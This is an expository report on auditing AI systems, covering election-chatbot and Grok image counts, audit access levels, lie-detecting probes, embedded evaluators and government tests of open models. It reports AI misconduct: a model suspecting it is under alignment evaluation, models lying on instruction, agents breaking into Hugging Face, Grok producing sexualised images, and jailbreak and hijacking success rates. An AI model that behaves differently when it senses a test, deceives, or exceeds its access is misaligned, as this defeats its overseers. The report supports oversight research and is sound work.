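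In a paired test, the evidence comes from the pairs whose outcomes differ. Suppose a tester submits 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the name. In 900 pairs, both names get the same result; in 65, only the first name gets an interview; in 35, only the second does. If the name made no difference, the 100 split pairs should divide roughly evenly, and chance would produce a gap this large fewer than five times in a thousand. The tester should also send some identical CVs twice to measure how often the system gives different results for the same CV.

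Rare failures are much harder to find. The chance of missing a failure of rate *p* in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. A regulator would therefore need about 300,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers. In a service that gives 10 million answers a day, that failure would happen about 100 times a day. Sending 300,000 prompts may be affordable, but a person who spent one minute grading each answer would need 5,000 hours.

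The same arithmetic applies when a test finds no failures. If 1,160 answers contain none, the tester can rule out only failure rates above about 0.26%. At 10 million conversations a day, a rate just below that would still mean nearly 26,000 failures daily. Outside tests measure common errors well, but for rare and severe ones, regulators have to rely more on usage records and incident reports.

### Seven chatbots and the voting questions

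Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a US nonprofit, commissioned the largest outside test of the midterms from the consultancy Dewey Digital. The nonprofit's founder, Gardner (2026), summarises the method in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The researchers used the exact wording of popular Google autocomplete suggestions as prompts. They asked about candidates and voting rules in 63 closely fought races, and had collected 151,872 answers by late October. The seven products tested were ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google Search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode.

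In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The graders judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going on the wrong day. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in a third of its voting answers, Copilot in a quarter and ChatGPT in a tenth. For voting questions in Spanish, 32% of attempts ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A test that graded only completed answers would have missed that difference.

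The overall figure of 13.9% depends on how many answers the researchers collected from each product, not on how many voters use it, so it is not the share of wrong answers that voters received. The rates for individual products are more useful to voters and to a regulator deciding which company to question.

Anthropic disputed the result for Claude. A spokesperson said that IFPG had collected some of its answers through an API, where Claude might have been running without all of its safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny, IFPG replied that it had separately compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. That comparison addresses Anthropic's objection, but it was internal. If IFPG published the paired answers, others could judge whether the API could explain much of Claude's error rate, which was three times ChatGPT's.

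Anthropic had run its own test before the election, using more than 200 prompts, each in three wordings. It reported that its models Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 triggered a web search on such questions 92% and 95% of the time. These rates don't measure whether the answers were correct, and Schaul and Duncan found that chatbots often made mistakes by citing websites that were wrong, many of which appeared to be partly AI-written.

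Anthropic's usage data suggest that future tests should include more questions about judicial races and ballot measures. *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting. Users mostly wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help with a decision when the topic was a judicial race or ballot measure. IFPG and NPR had concentrated on better-known contests. Outside testers can measure how a chatbot answers questions about judges, but they need the provider's data to learn how many people ask them.

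### Counting Grok's images

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok in large numbers to undress people in photographs that others had posted. Grok published the results as replies, so researchers could count them without testing Grok themselves. Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 of the images on 2 January for *Grok Unleashed*, a report that the European nonprofit AI Forensics published three days later. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published larger estimates within the month. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, give the newspaper's method, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces CCDH's counts.

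| | AI Forensics | The New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images analysed | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| Dates of those images | 25 December to 1 January | 1 to 7 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| What counted | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share of images | 53% | At least 41% | 65% |
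| Estimated total | None | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

Much of the difference between the three shares comes from what each group counted. In the AI Forensics sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire were women, so images of women in minimal attire made up about 43% of all images, close to the newspaper's 41%. CCDH also counted sexual poses and fluids intended to look sexual. Sampling error hardly matters, since a random sample of 20,000 images has a margin of error of less than one percentage point.

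Software did most of the classifying. AI Forensics used a Google model, then checked 100 images by hand and said the results confirmed the shares. A check of that size has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so it could detect a badly faulty classifier but not a moderately biased one. The newspaper used one model to find women in the images and another to judge whether an image was sexual, and its staff reviewed a selection.

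The figures for children are much less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of likely children in its sample and extrapolated to about 23,000, with sampling error alone giving a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. AI Forensics found 30 images of young women and girls in minimal attire in a sample of the same size, less than a third as many. Random error can't explain that gap, so differences in dates, definitions or judgements of age must matter more, though even the lowest estimate would justify an urgent response. By December, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) referred to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which treats the estimate as a minimum and replaces "sexualised images" with a legally defined category.

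Authorities acted quickly at first, as AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) shows. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. On 12 January the UK communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January. The French investigation began before the counts were published, so the research cannot have prompted every response, but it gave officials an independent measure of the scale of the abuse within days. The preservation order protected evidence that no outsider could collect.

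X meanwhile restricted image generation to paying users and then said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics repeated its count on 13 and 14 January and found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to under 10%. This is probably the best use of the method, because it checks a company's claimed fix against what the system produces. CCDH also checked whether images had been removed. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still accessible on 15 January.

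None of these counts covered what users made in private. The restrictions on X did not extend to Grok's own app and website, as Conger and colleagues noted, and output there is not public by default. A regulator that watched only X could have concluded that the problem was nearly over when part of it had moved to the app and website.

The formal investigations have taken far longer than the counting. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its Grok case in mid-October. In early December, as an EU ban on AI tools for creating fake nudes took effect, Vergnolle called the Commission's investigation a test of whether Europe can enforce its existing rules.

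### What can spoil an outside test

A study that runs for weeks may average over several different systems if the provider updates the product during that time. This probably happened in the voting test. Over the whole study, the chatbots cited campaign websites slightly less often than social media, but in October they cited campaign websites about two and a half times as often as all social platforms combined. Testers can detect such shifts by sending a fixed set of control prompts every day. They should also keep the original answers, because companies often change a product after criticism. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, and Anthropic said it had recently updated Claude's default instructions for requests for voting advice. Rerunning the prompts now may therefore produce better answers even if the original result was correct.

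Personalisation causes a different error. A new account shows what a first-time user would receive, but the answers a regular user gets may reflect their location, earlier chats and stated opinions. An MIT study of 16 million election answers found that chatbots were sensitive to steering (reported in Fortune, 2025). Testing several personas helps, but a tester can script only a few of the histories that real users have. Volunteers with browser extensions cover more of them.

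Companies may also block test accounts, since thousands of automated questions look much like abuse. Testers then lose data, and if the provider closes the accounts that ask the most alarming questions, the remaining answers will make the system look safer than it is. Testers should report how many accounts they lost and what those accounts had been asking. Regulators also need some accounts that nobody can trace to them, because a company could treat officials differently from other users, as Uber did with city officials.

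The model itself may respond to signs of a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) describes testing a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. This makes good behaviour in such a test weaker evidence about ordinary use, although the figure does not show that the suspicion improved the model's behaviour. At that rate, only about 40 of 1,000 test runs would contain no such suspicion. That is too few to measure most differences in behaviour, and those runs may be unusual in other ways.

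This problem is probably smaller for a question about registration deadlines, because a prompt copied from a search engine looks like any other customer's, whereas evaluations of a model's goals often use elaborate invented situations. Collecting public output avoids the problem almost entirely, because the requests come from real users. The problem grows when the tester has to stage something rare, such as an agent finding a way around its restrictions. It is hard for outsiders to detect because many products hide some or all of the model's reasoning. Outsiders can vary how realistic a scenario looks and see whether the behaviour changes, or ask a regulator to compare their results with records of real use.

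### Legal protection for testers

Much of this work may break a company's terms of service, which often forbid automated collection, fake accounts or attempts to get around safeguards. Elon Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its finding that hate speech on X had increased, arguing that the group had gathered its data illegally. A court dismissed the case, but Conger and colleagues reported in January 2026 that an appeal was pending. Even a lawsuit that fails can require years of legal work from a small organisation. A company can also stop research without going to court. Facebook disabled the accounts of the researchers behind the Ad Observatory in 2021, saying they had broken its rules against scraping.

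US law gives testers some protection from prosecution. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to create fake profiles on job sites to test for discrimination. A federal court held that breaking the sites' terms to do this would not violate the main US anti-hacking law. The ruling does not prevent a company from closing an account or suing for breach of contract.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies make two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue researchers who test a company's systems in good faith and follow set rules, for example on privacy and on reporting dangerous flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, would protect their accounts, either by having an independent body such as a university approve the researchers in advance or by giving them a fair way to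 appeal a suspension. Without this protection, a company that had promised not to sue could still stop a study by suspending the researcher's account.

Providers reasonably object that a person trying to extract instructions for a weapon can also claim to be a researcher, and a filter can't tell them apart. Approval in advance would help, but it takes time and could exclude journalists or critics if companies controlled it. The Grok researchers published within days, which would have been very hard if they had needed approval first. It would make sense to require approval only for tests that try to produce dangerous material, and to protect ordinary questions and the collection of public posts automatically, provided that testers look after personal data.

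Voluntary promises also leave the choice with the company. A legislature could make terms of service unenforceable against qualifying research and forbid retaliation against the researchers. But these protections would not help where the test itself is a crime. Someone who prompts an image generator to see whether it will produce sexual images of children may commit an offence if it does. In November 2025, the UK government proposed an exception that would let it authorise AI developers and child protection organisations to run such tests. Without such permission, outsiders can count the illegal images that a system has already made public, but they can't check whether it would make more without risking prosecution.

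## Examining a model from inside

An outside test can show that a chatbot favors certain applicants, but not whether the cause is the model, a filter or the employer's instructions. Only the provider can give an auditor the access needed to find the cause, and providers are reluctant to do so.

### What each level of access allows

A language model writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time. To choose the next one, it converts the text so far into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new ones. The last step gives every possible next word or fragment a probability. Auditors can ask to see any of these stages and the material the provider used to build the model.

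| What the auditor receives | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Answers only (black-box access) | Ask test questions, compare paired inputs, try by hand to get round the safeguards |
| Word probabilities | See how close the model came to a different answer; search more efficiently for inputs that defeat the safeguards |
| Internal activity, meaning the numbers that the layers produce for a given input | Study what the model has registered about the user or the question; train a program to recognise signs of a lie |
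| Weights, with permission to change a copy | Calculate which inputs are likely to cause a failure; retrain the model to see whether abilities that the provider suppressed come back |
| Training data | Look for biased, illegal or copied material; check whether the model had already seen the test questions |
| Internal documents, code and staff | Learn what shortcuts the provider took, what its own tests found and how it responded |

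An auditor who has the weights can calculate everything in the rows above the weights row. The training data and documents are separate, so an auditor with all the weights may still not know what the model learned from.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that audits based only on a model's answers miss too much. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs a chatbot can receive, so they will probably miss a failure that needs an unusual trigger. They also see only the combined result of the model and its filters. If a filter blocks every dangerous answer during the test, they can't tell what the same model would do behind a weaker filter in another company's product. A provider that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the chatbot for its reasons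 doesn't help much, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

White-box access helps with several of these problems. From the weights, an auditor can calculate how a small change to each part of the input would change the output, and use this to search for inputs that make the model fail instead of guessing at them. Some of the inputs found this way look like gibberish that no human tester would think of typing. The auditor can also retrain a copy of the model to see what someone who stole the weights could make it do. Providers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples removed nearly all of that protection.

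A model's internal activity can sometimes provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot flatters its users' political views. If the auditor sees only the chatbot's answers, they can only collect examples in which it doesn't. Access to internal activity lets the auditor train a classifier to predict from that activity whether the user claimed to be liberal or conservative. If the classifier can't, the model probably lacks the information it would need to flatter the user's views. This inference depends on the quality of the classifier, and the paper acknowledges that methods for interpreting models are imperfect.

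Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system, works for any type of model and carries less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with the case for also giving auditors deeper access, since an auditor who studied only the weights could miss a fault in the product around them. But Cen and Alur treat the system's answers as a reliable guide to how it behaves in practice, which is true only if the company doesn't interfere with the test.

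### How much access, data and compute an audit needs

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much deeper access improves an audit and whether other resources can replace it. They simulated three audits in which a small neural network, called a probe, acted as the auditor. The probe received what an auditor with a given level of access would see and estimated the answer to the audit question. They varied the level of access, the number of queries and the size of the probe (their measure of compute), and ran every combination 64 times. Because they knew the correct answers, they could score the probe's estimates.

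| | Unfairness between groups | Swapped answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | At most 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
| Size of the probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
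| What helped most | Queries and compute | Access | Access to one internal layer |

In the fairness audit, the probe estimated the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a screening tool gives men an average score of 0.60 and women 0.52, the gap is 0.08. More queries reduced the estimate's average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and access to the model's internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them. A regulator that wants to know whether hiring software selects men and women at different rates should ask for more queries before it asks for the weights.

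The second audit tested whether the probe could distinguish genuine answers from manipulated ones. Suppose an auditor submits the CV of an applicant whom the software would reject, and the company returns the software's answer to a similar CV that earned an interview. In the simulation, the developer always substituted an input close to the real one that produced the opposite result with a similar level of confidence.

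The researchers scored this task with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Given only the model's yes-or-no outputs, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a bare "yes" contains no information about which CV produced it.

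The score rose by 0.08 on average when the probe also had access to the model's raw numerical score, by another 0.06 with the layer nearest the output, and by another 0.05 with the layer nearest the input. Together, these gains bring the average to only about 0.69, although the best combinations did better. The developer in the simulation handed over genuine internal activity from the substitute input, and one that falsified this activity too might be harder to catch.

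The probe judged each answer separately, but a regulator could also guard against swapped answers by sending the same CVs through ordinary customer accounts and comparing the results. This comparison needs no internal access, but it works only for systems that outsiders can use.

For the third audit, Goyal and colleagues used transcripts of conversations in which a language model was instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to the internal layers, the probes scored 0.90. With access to one internal layer, they scored 0.92 using just 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A provider could therefore give an auditor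 most of what this task requires without handing over the weights.

The value of access differed between models. Probes given only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model. An access rule that works for one model may therefore be too strict or too lax for another.

The scores fell sharply when the researchers tried the probes on unfamiliar kinds of lies, such as a model's claim not to know an answer after the user has revealed a harmful purpose. With the most data and full access, the average dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from its usual one, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. Probes trained on more transcripts tended to do worse on new kinds of lies. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise traces of the instruction to deceive.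 A deployed chatbot that misleads a customer will often have received no such instruction.

AUROC can make a detector seem better than it would be in use. The last column below, which is not from the paper, gives a rough estimate of the share of lies a detector would catch if it raised a false alarm on 1% of honest replies. The estimate assumes that the detector's suspicion scores for lies and for honest replies follow bell curves of equal width.

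| Resources | AUROC | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no internal layers | 0.90 | 30% |
| 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.92 | 37% |
| 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.98 | 72% |
| 3,000 transcripts, all the layers tested, unfamiliar lies | 0.67 | 4% |

A company that presents a lie detector as a safeguard should have to show how well the detector performs on kinds of lies it wasn't trained on.

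These figures are too preliminary to set legal thresholds. The classifiers in the first two tasks take only five numbers as input, and the lies come from a benchmark, not from real customers. A different auditing method might achieve more with the same resources, and the study did not test access to weights, training data or documents. The broader pattern, that which resource is scarce depends on the audit question, is more dependable because it has a plausible explanation in each case. Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and compute together for each type of audit. If a company refuses one, the auditor can ask whether more of another would be enough.

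### Secrets, security and privacy

Companies have serious reasons to refuse deep access. Weights, code and training methods are trade secrets. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without its filters, so a leak could endanger the public as well as the company. Training data and usage records contain personal information about people who never agreed to an inspection.

Some companies have gone further and argued that deep access is unnecessary. While lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated, and outputs alone were not enough in the swapped-answer experiment. Black-box access also has risks. Goyal and colleagues cite research that used ordinary APIs to extract training data and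 work out hidden characteristics of a model. Deep and black-box access both carry risk, to different degrees, and several methods can reduce it.

With remote execution, the weights stay on the provider's servers and the auditor's test travels to them. In one version, it works like this:

1. The provider gives the auditor mock versions of the model and the data, which the auditor can examine freely.
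2. The auditor writes a test and makes sure that it runs on the mock versions.
3. The provider runs the test on the real model and data.
4. The auditor receives the results, but no copy of the weights.

Even the results of an examination can reveal secrets. Casper and colleagues point out that a small subset of the weights may be harmless to share, but certain calculations that combine weights with internal activity could let someone reconstruct the model. They therefore want a procedure that lets a company object to a specific request and has someone else decide. They also say that designing a flexible, comprehensive and secure interface is an unsolved research problem.

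With remote execution, the auditor must still trust that the company ran the test on the right model. Attested computing could reduce that dependence. Some processors can produce a signed record of which program and files they loaded, including a digital fingerprint of the model. The auditor can check the signature and confirm that the fingerprint matches the model under audit. The company would then find it much harder to substitute another model during a test, but the auditor would still have to trust the processor's maker. The auditor would also need similar records from the servers that handle customers' requests, since a company could otherwise present one model for inspection and sell another.

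On-site rooms allow more flexible work. Auditors examine the model at the company's premises, on machines from which they can't copy it. The International Atomic Energy Agency has long inspected nuclear facilities on site, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Sending skilled people to each company is expensive, however. Confidentiality agreements, training and penalties can discourage auditors from leaking what they learn, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own employees may be the greater danger to its secrets, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from their competitors.

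Auditors can often test a model's internals without using real conversations, for example by studying how it reacts to invented CVs. If a question requires customers' records, the same privacy safeguards apply as for usage statistics, such as reporting only totals from a sample of records kept in a secure room.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a company for weeks or months with access similar to an employee's. Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised this after the company's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the break-in.

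Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that the usual test of a finished model comes too late, because a company may use the model internally long before releasing it, and some of the most severe risks could arise then. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use and how staff respond to an alarm. A tester who only sends questions to the model can't check these procedures.

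More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about what would make embedded evaluators' work credible. GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, recommended in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the assessments be continuous and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter. OpenAI's own terms include time to fix the problems assessors find before the findings are published, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is reasonable for a security flaw that others could exploit, but it also gives the company some control over when bad news appears.

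OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the pilot's terms in unusual detail, so readers can compare them with the letter.

| The open letter's condition | Transluce's terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The same access as senior employees who assess similar risks | A handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses; selected internal evaluations; many transcripts. OpenAI decides on further requests |
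| No payment that depends on the findings | No payment; OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace |
| Publication of findings, subject to temporary redactions for a few protected interests | OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce may publish nothing about results on internal-only models |
| Direct contact with the company's board | The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can raise concerns with it directly |

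Transluce itself calls this access "not comparable" to an employee's. The ban on publishing results for internal-only models is a serious weakness, because internal use is the main reason to embed evaluators. But Transluce will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can judge how far to trust its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people over four months, and also treats the right to disclose limits on access as essential.

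Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She values interviews because employees can point out what an evaluator has overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Transluce's six weeks begin in early December 2026, so it is too early to know whether its staff will find anything an outside test would have missed.

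### Public and private auditors

OpenAI chose these evaluators and must approve each staff member Transluce sends. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that the field is too close to the industry. He reports that some of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations share board members, and that many grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in catastrophic AI risk. The head of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. None of this shows that any finding was wrong, and most people with the necessary skills come from a small professional world. But evaluators with similar backgrounds and donors may look for similar risks and neglect others, such as discrimination in hiring.

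Governments could do more of the work themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares how nine auditing regimes, most of them in the United States, divide the work between public and private bodies. Public bodies were more involved where accidents could seriously harm outsiders, risks were uncertain, auditors handled sensitive information, or checking a company's claims was expensive. In aviation, public bodies help design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body supervises them.

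Advanced AI resembles aviation in these respects, so the paper recommends that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internals. Private firms could handle most black-box tests, as well as security and management audits, under public supervision. A large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for this, though that estimate is rough. The comparison shows how governments have divided the work but doesn't measure which division catches the most faults.

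Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, put more weight on private auditors, partly because they doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise and flexibility. Their framework, published in January 2026, covers whole companies as well as models, including information security, internal use and how managers make safety decisions. It grades audits by four levels of assurance, which tell readers how much an auditor had to take on trust:

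- Level 1 matches the best current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. The paper recommends it as a baseline for all providers of frontier AI, meaning systems no more than a year behind the most capable.
- Level 2 requires more non-public information and looks at the company's risks as a whole. The paper proposes it as a near-term goal for the leading companies.
- Levels 3 and 4 take progressively less on trust, until the auditor can rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

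An audit report at any level would state the conditions under which its conclusions hold and would expire when those conditions no longer hold, for example after a major change to the model. To protect independence, the paper proposes disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and a supervisory body modelled on the one that oversees US accounting firms. It also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors other than through the company they audit. Several of its authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably gain work from such a system, so its preference for private auditors deserves some caution.

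Both proposals would use private auditors under public supervision. They differ mainly on who should examine the most sensitive models from inside. Cohen and colleagues propose that the regulator assign the auditors and that fees from companies pay for them, which would be a practical compromise for a small regulator. It would need only a few people who can tell a good audit from a poor one, rather than hundreds of employees.

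### The French trial

France's data protection authority, CNIL, has tested whether its staff could use audit tools. Van Quathem, a data protection lawyer, describes a trial of two programs, IBEX and Algocate. IBEX explains why a system reached a decision, and Algocate checks whether a decision is justified under a given set of standards. Both work with black-box access, so an inspector could use them without the company's model weights.

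CNIL had some of its agents try the tools in an invented scenario and asked them whether the explanations were understandable, whether they helped to show how the system worked, and whether the tools would make inspections easier. The agents found problems with the tools' complexity and with using them in real conditions. Some would have preferred a general explanation of how the system works to explanations of single decisions. An explanation of why the software rejected one applicant may help that person to appeal, but an inspector can learn little from it about how the software treats everyone else. Van Quathem concludes that the tools need further improvement before regulators can use them effectively. The trial did not test whether the tools help inspectors to find violations.

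CNIL has since turned to the more specific question of whether someone can extract personal data from a model. In June 2025 it began a project with France's cybersecurity agency and other public bodies to build a library of tests for this. As CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) explains, European data protection authorities had concluded that the EU's privacy law applies to many models trained on personal data, because models can memorise what they learn from. To show that its model falls outside the law, a company will very often have to demonstrate that the model resists extraction. Privacy is therefore a reason for inspection as well as an objection to it, because a regulator can't verify the company's claim without testing the model. CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026) invited organisations to try the library in March 2026. Inspectors may find it easier to use than the earlier tools,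 because a successful extraction produces personal data that they can check.

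## What open models allow outsiders to check

Once outside researchers have downloaded an open model's weights, they can do much of the work that would otherwise require the developer's permission. The developer of a closed model can refuse that permission, as OpenAI can when Transluce requests more access.

### What a downloaded copy changes

A tester with a private copy of a model can send it as many prompts as the hardware allows, without needing an account that the developer could close. A customer who sent 300,000 prompts to look for a failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers could lose their account. The tester can also record the model's internal activity, retrain it or try to break its safeguards without asking the developer for an exemption.

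The main expense in testing an open model is hardware. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, has 320 billion parameters according to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, the weights fill 320 gigabytes, more than a single AI chip can hold, so a tester has to rent or buy several. Public agencies can afford this. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one long simulated attack with the earlier GLM-5.2 at about $46. That run used 100 million tokens, the words or word fragments a model reads and writes.

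Downloaded weights also stay the same. A provider can change the model behind an API at any time, and once it retires the model, outsiders can no longer check published findings about it. An investigator with the weights can calculate a digital fingerprint of the files and store it with the prompts, software and settings. Years later, another laboratory can confirm that it has the same files and repeat the test. It also needs the original prompts and settings, because they can change the results. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, got mathematics scores 5–10% lower from GLM-5.2 when it left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

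### Government tests without the developer's help

CAISI has used open weights to evaluate several Chinese models. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and ran them on rented servers. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set up the model correctly, then ran its own tests. CAISI sent nothing to Z.ai's API, so the company could not block the questions or learn what they were.

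An earlier evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025), compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four US models on 19 benchmarks. The best US model solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents built on that model were also 12 times more likely than those built on the US models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

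The US commerce secretary said these results showed that "American AI dominates". A government that wants its own country's companies to win is not a neutral judge, so outsiders should be able to repeat its tests. They can if the model's weights are open and the test questions are public.

CAISI keeps some of its questions private for a good reason. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, placed the model about eight months behind the leading US models, while DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. CAISI had committed itself to a set of nine benchmarks before it saw the results, and two of them were not public. Five of the nine show how uneven the gap was:

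| Test | Are the questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition | Yes | 97% | 100% |
| Repairing real software | Yes | 74% | 81% |
| Hacking puzzles | Yes | 32%, estimated from a subset | 71% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | No | 44% | 78% |
| Abstract reasoning | No, though some third parties may have seen them | 46% | 79% |

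DeepSeek's model did badly on both non-public tests, as one would expect if its training data included some public questions. But it also did badly on the public hacking puzzles, so prior exposure can't be the whole explanation. The model may be weaker at these tasks.

To put such scores on one scale, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)). CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales ability so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. This 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. CAISI got the "eight months" by finding when US models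 had reached DeepSeek's score. A single ability score can't show that a model is nearly equal in mathematics but far behind in hacking.

GLM-5.2 did better than DeepSeek's models on some security tests. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, and none of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried succeeded against it. But when ten tasks asked it to build working attack code without stating a malicious purpose, it refused none of them. The difference between GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models is a reason to judge each model separately rather than by its country of origin.

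The language of the test also matters. CAISI examined Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, so an English-only test would have missed most of the agreement.

### Repeating a result

In September 2026, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model so far at hacking. The security firm Irregular also tested the model's hacking ability and found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

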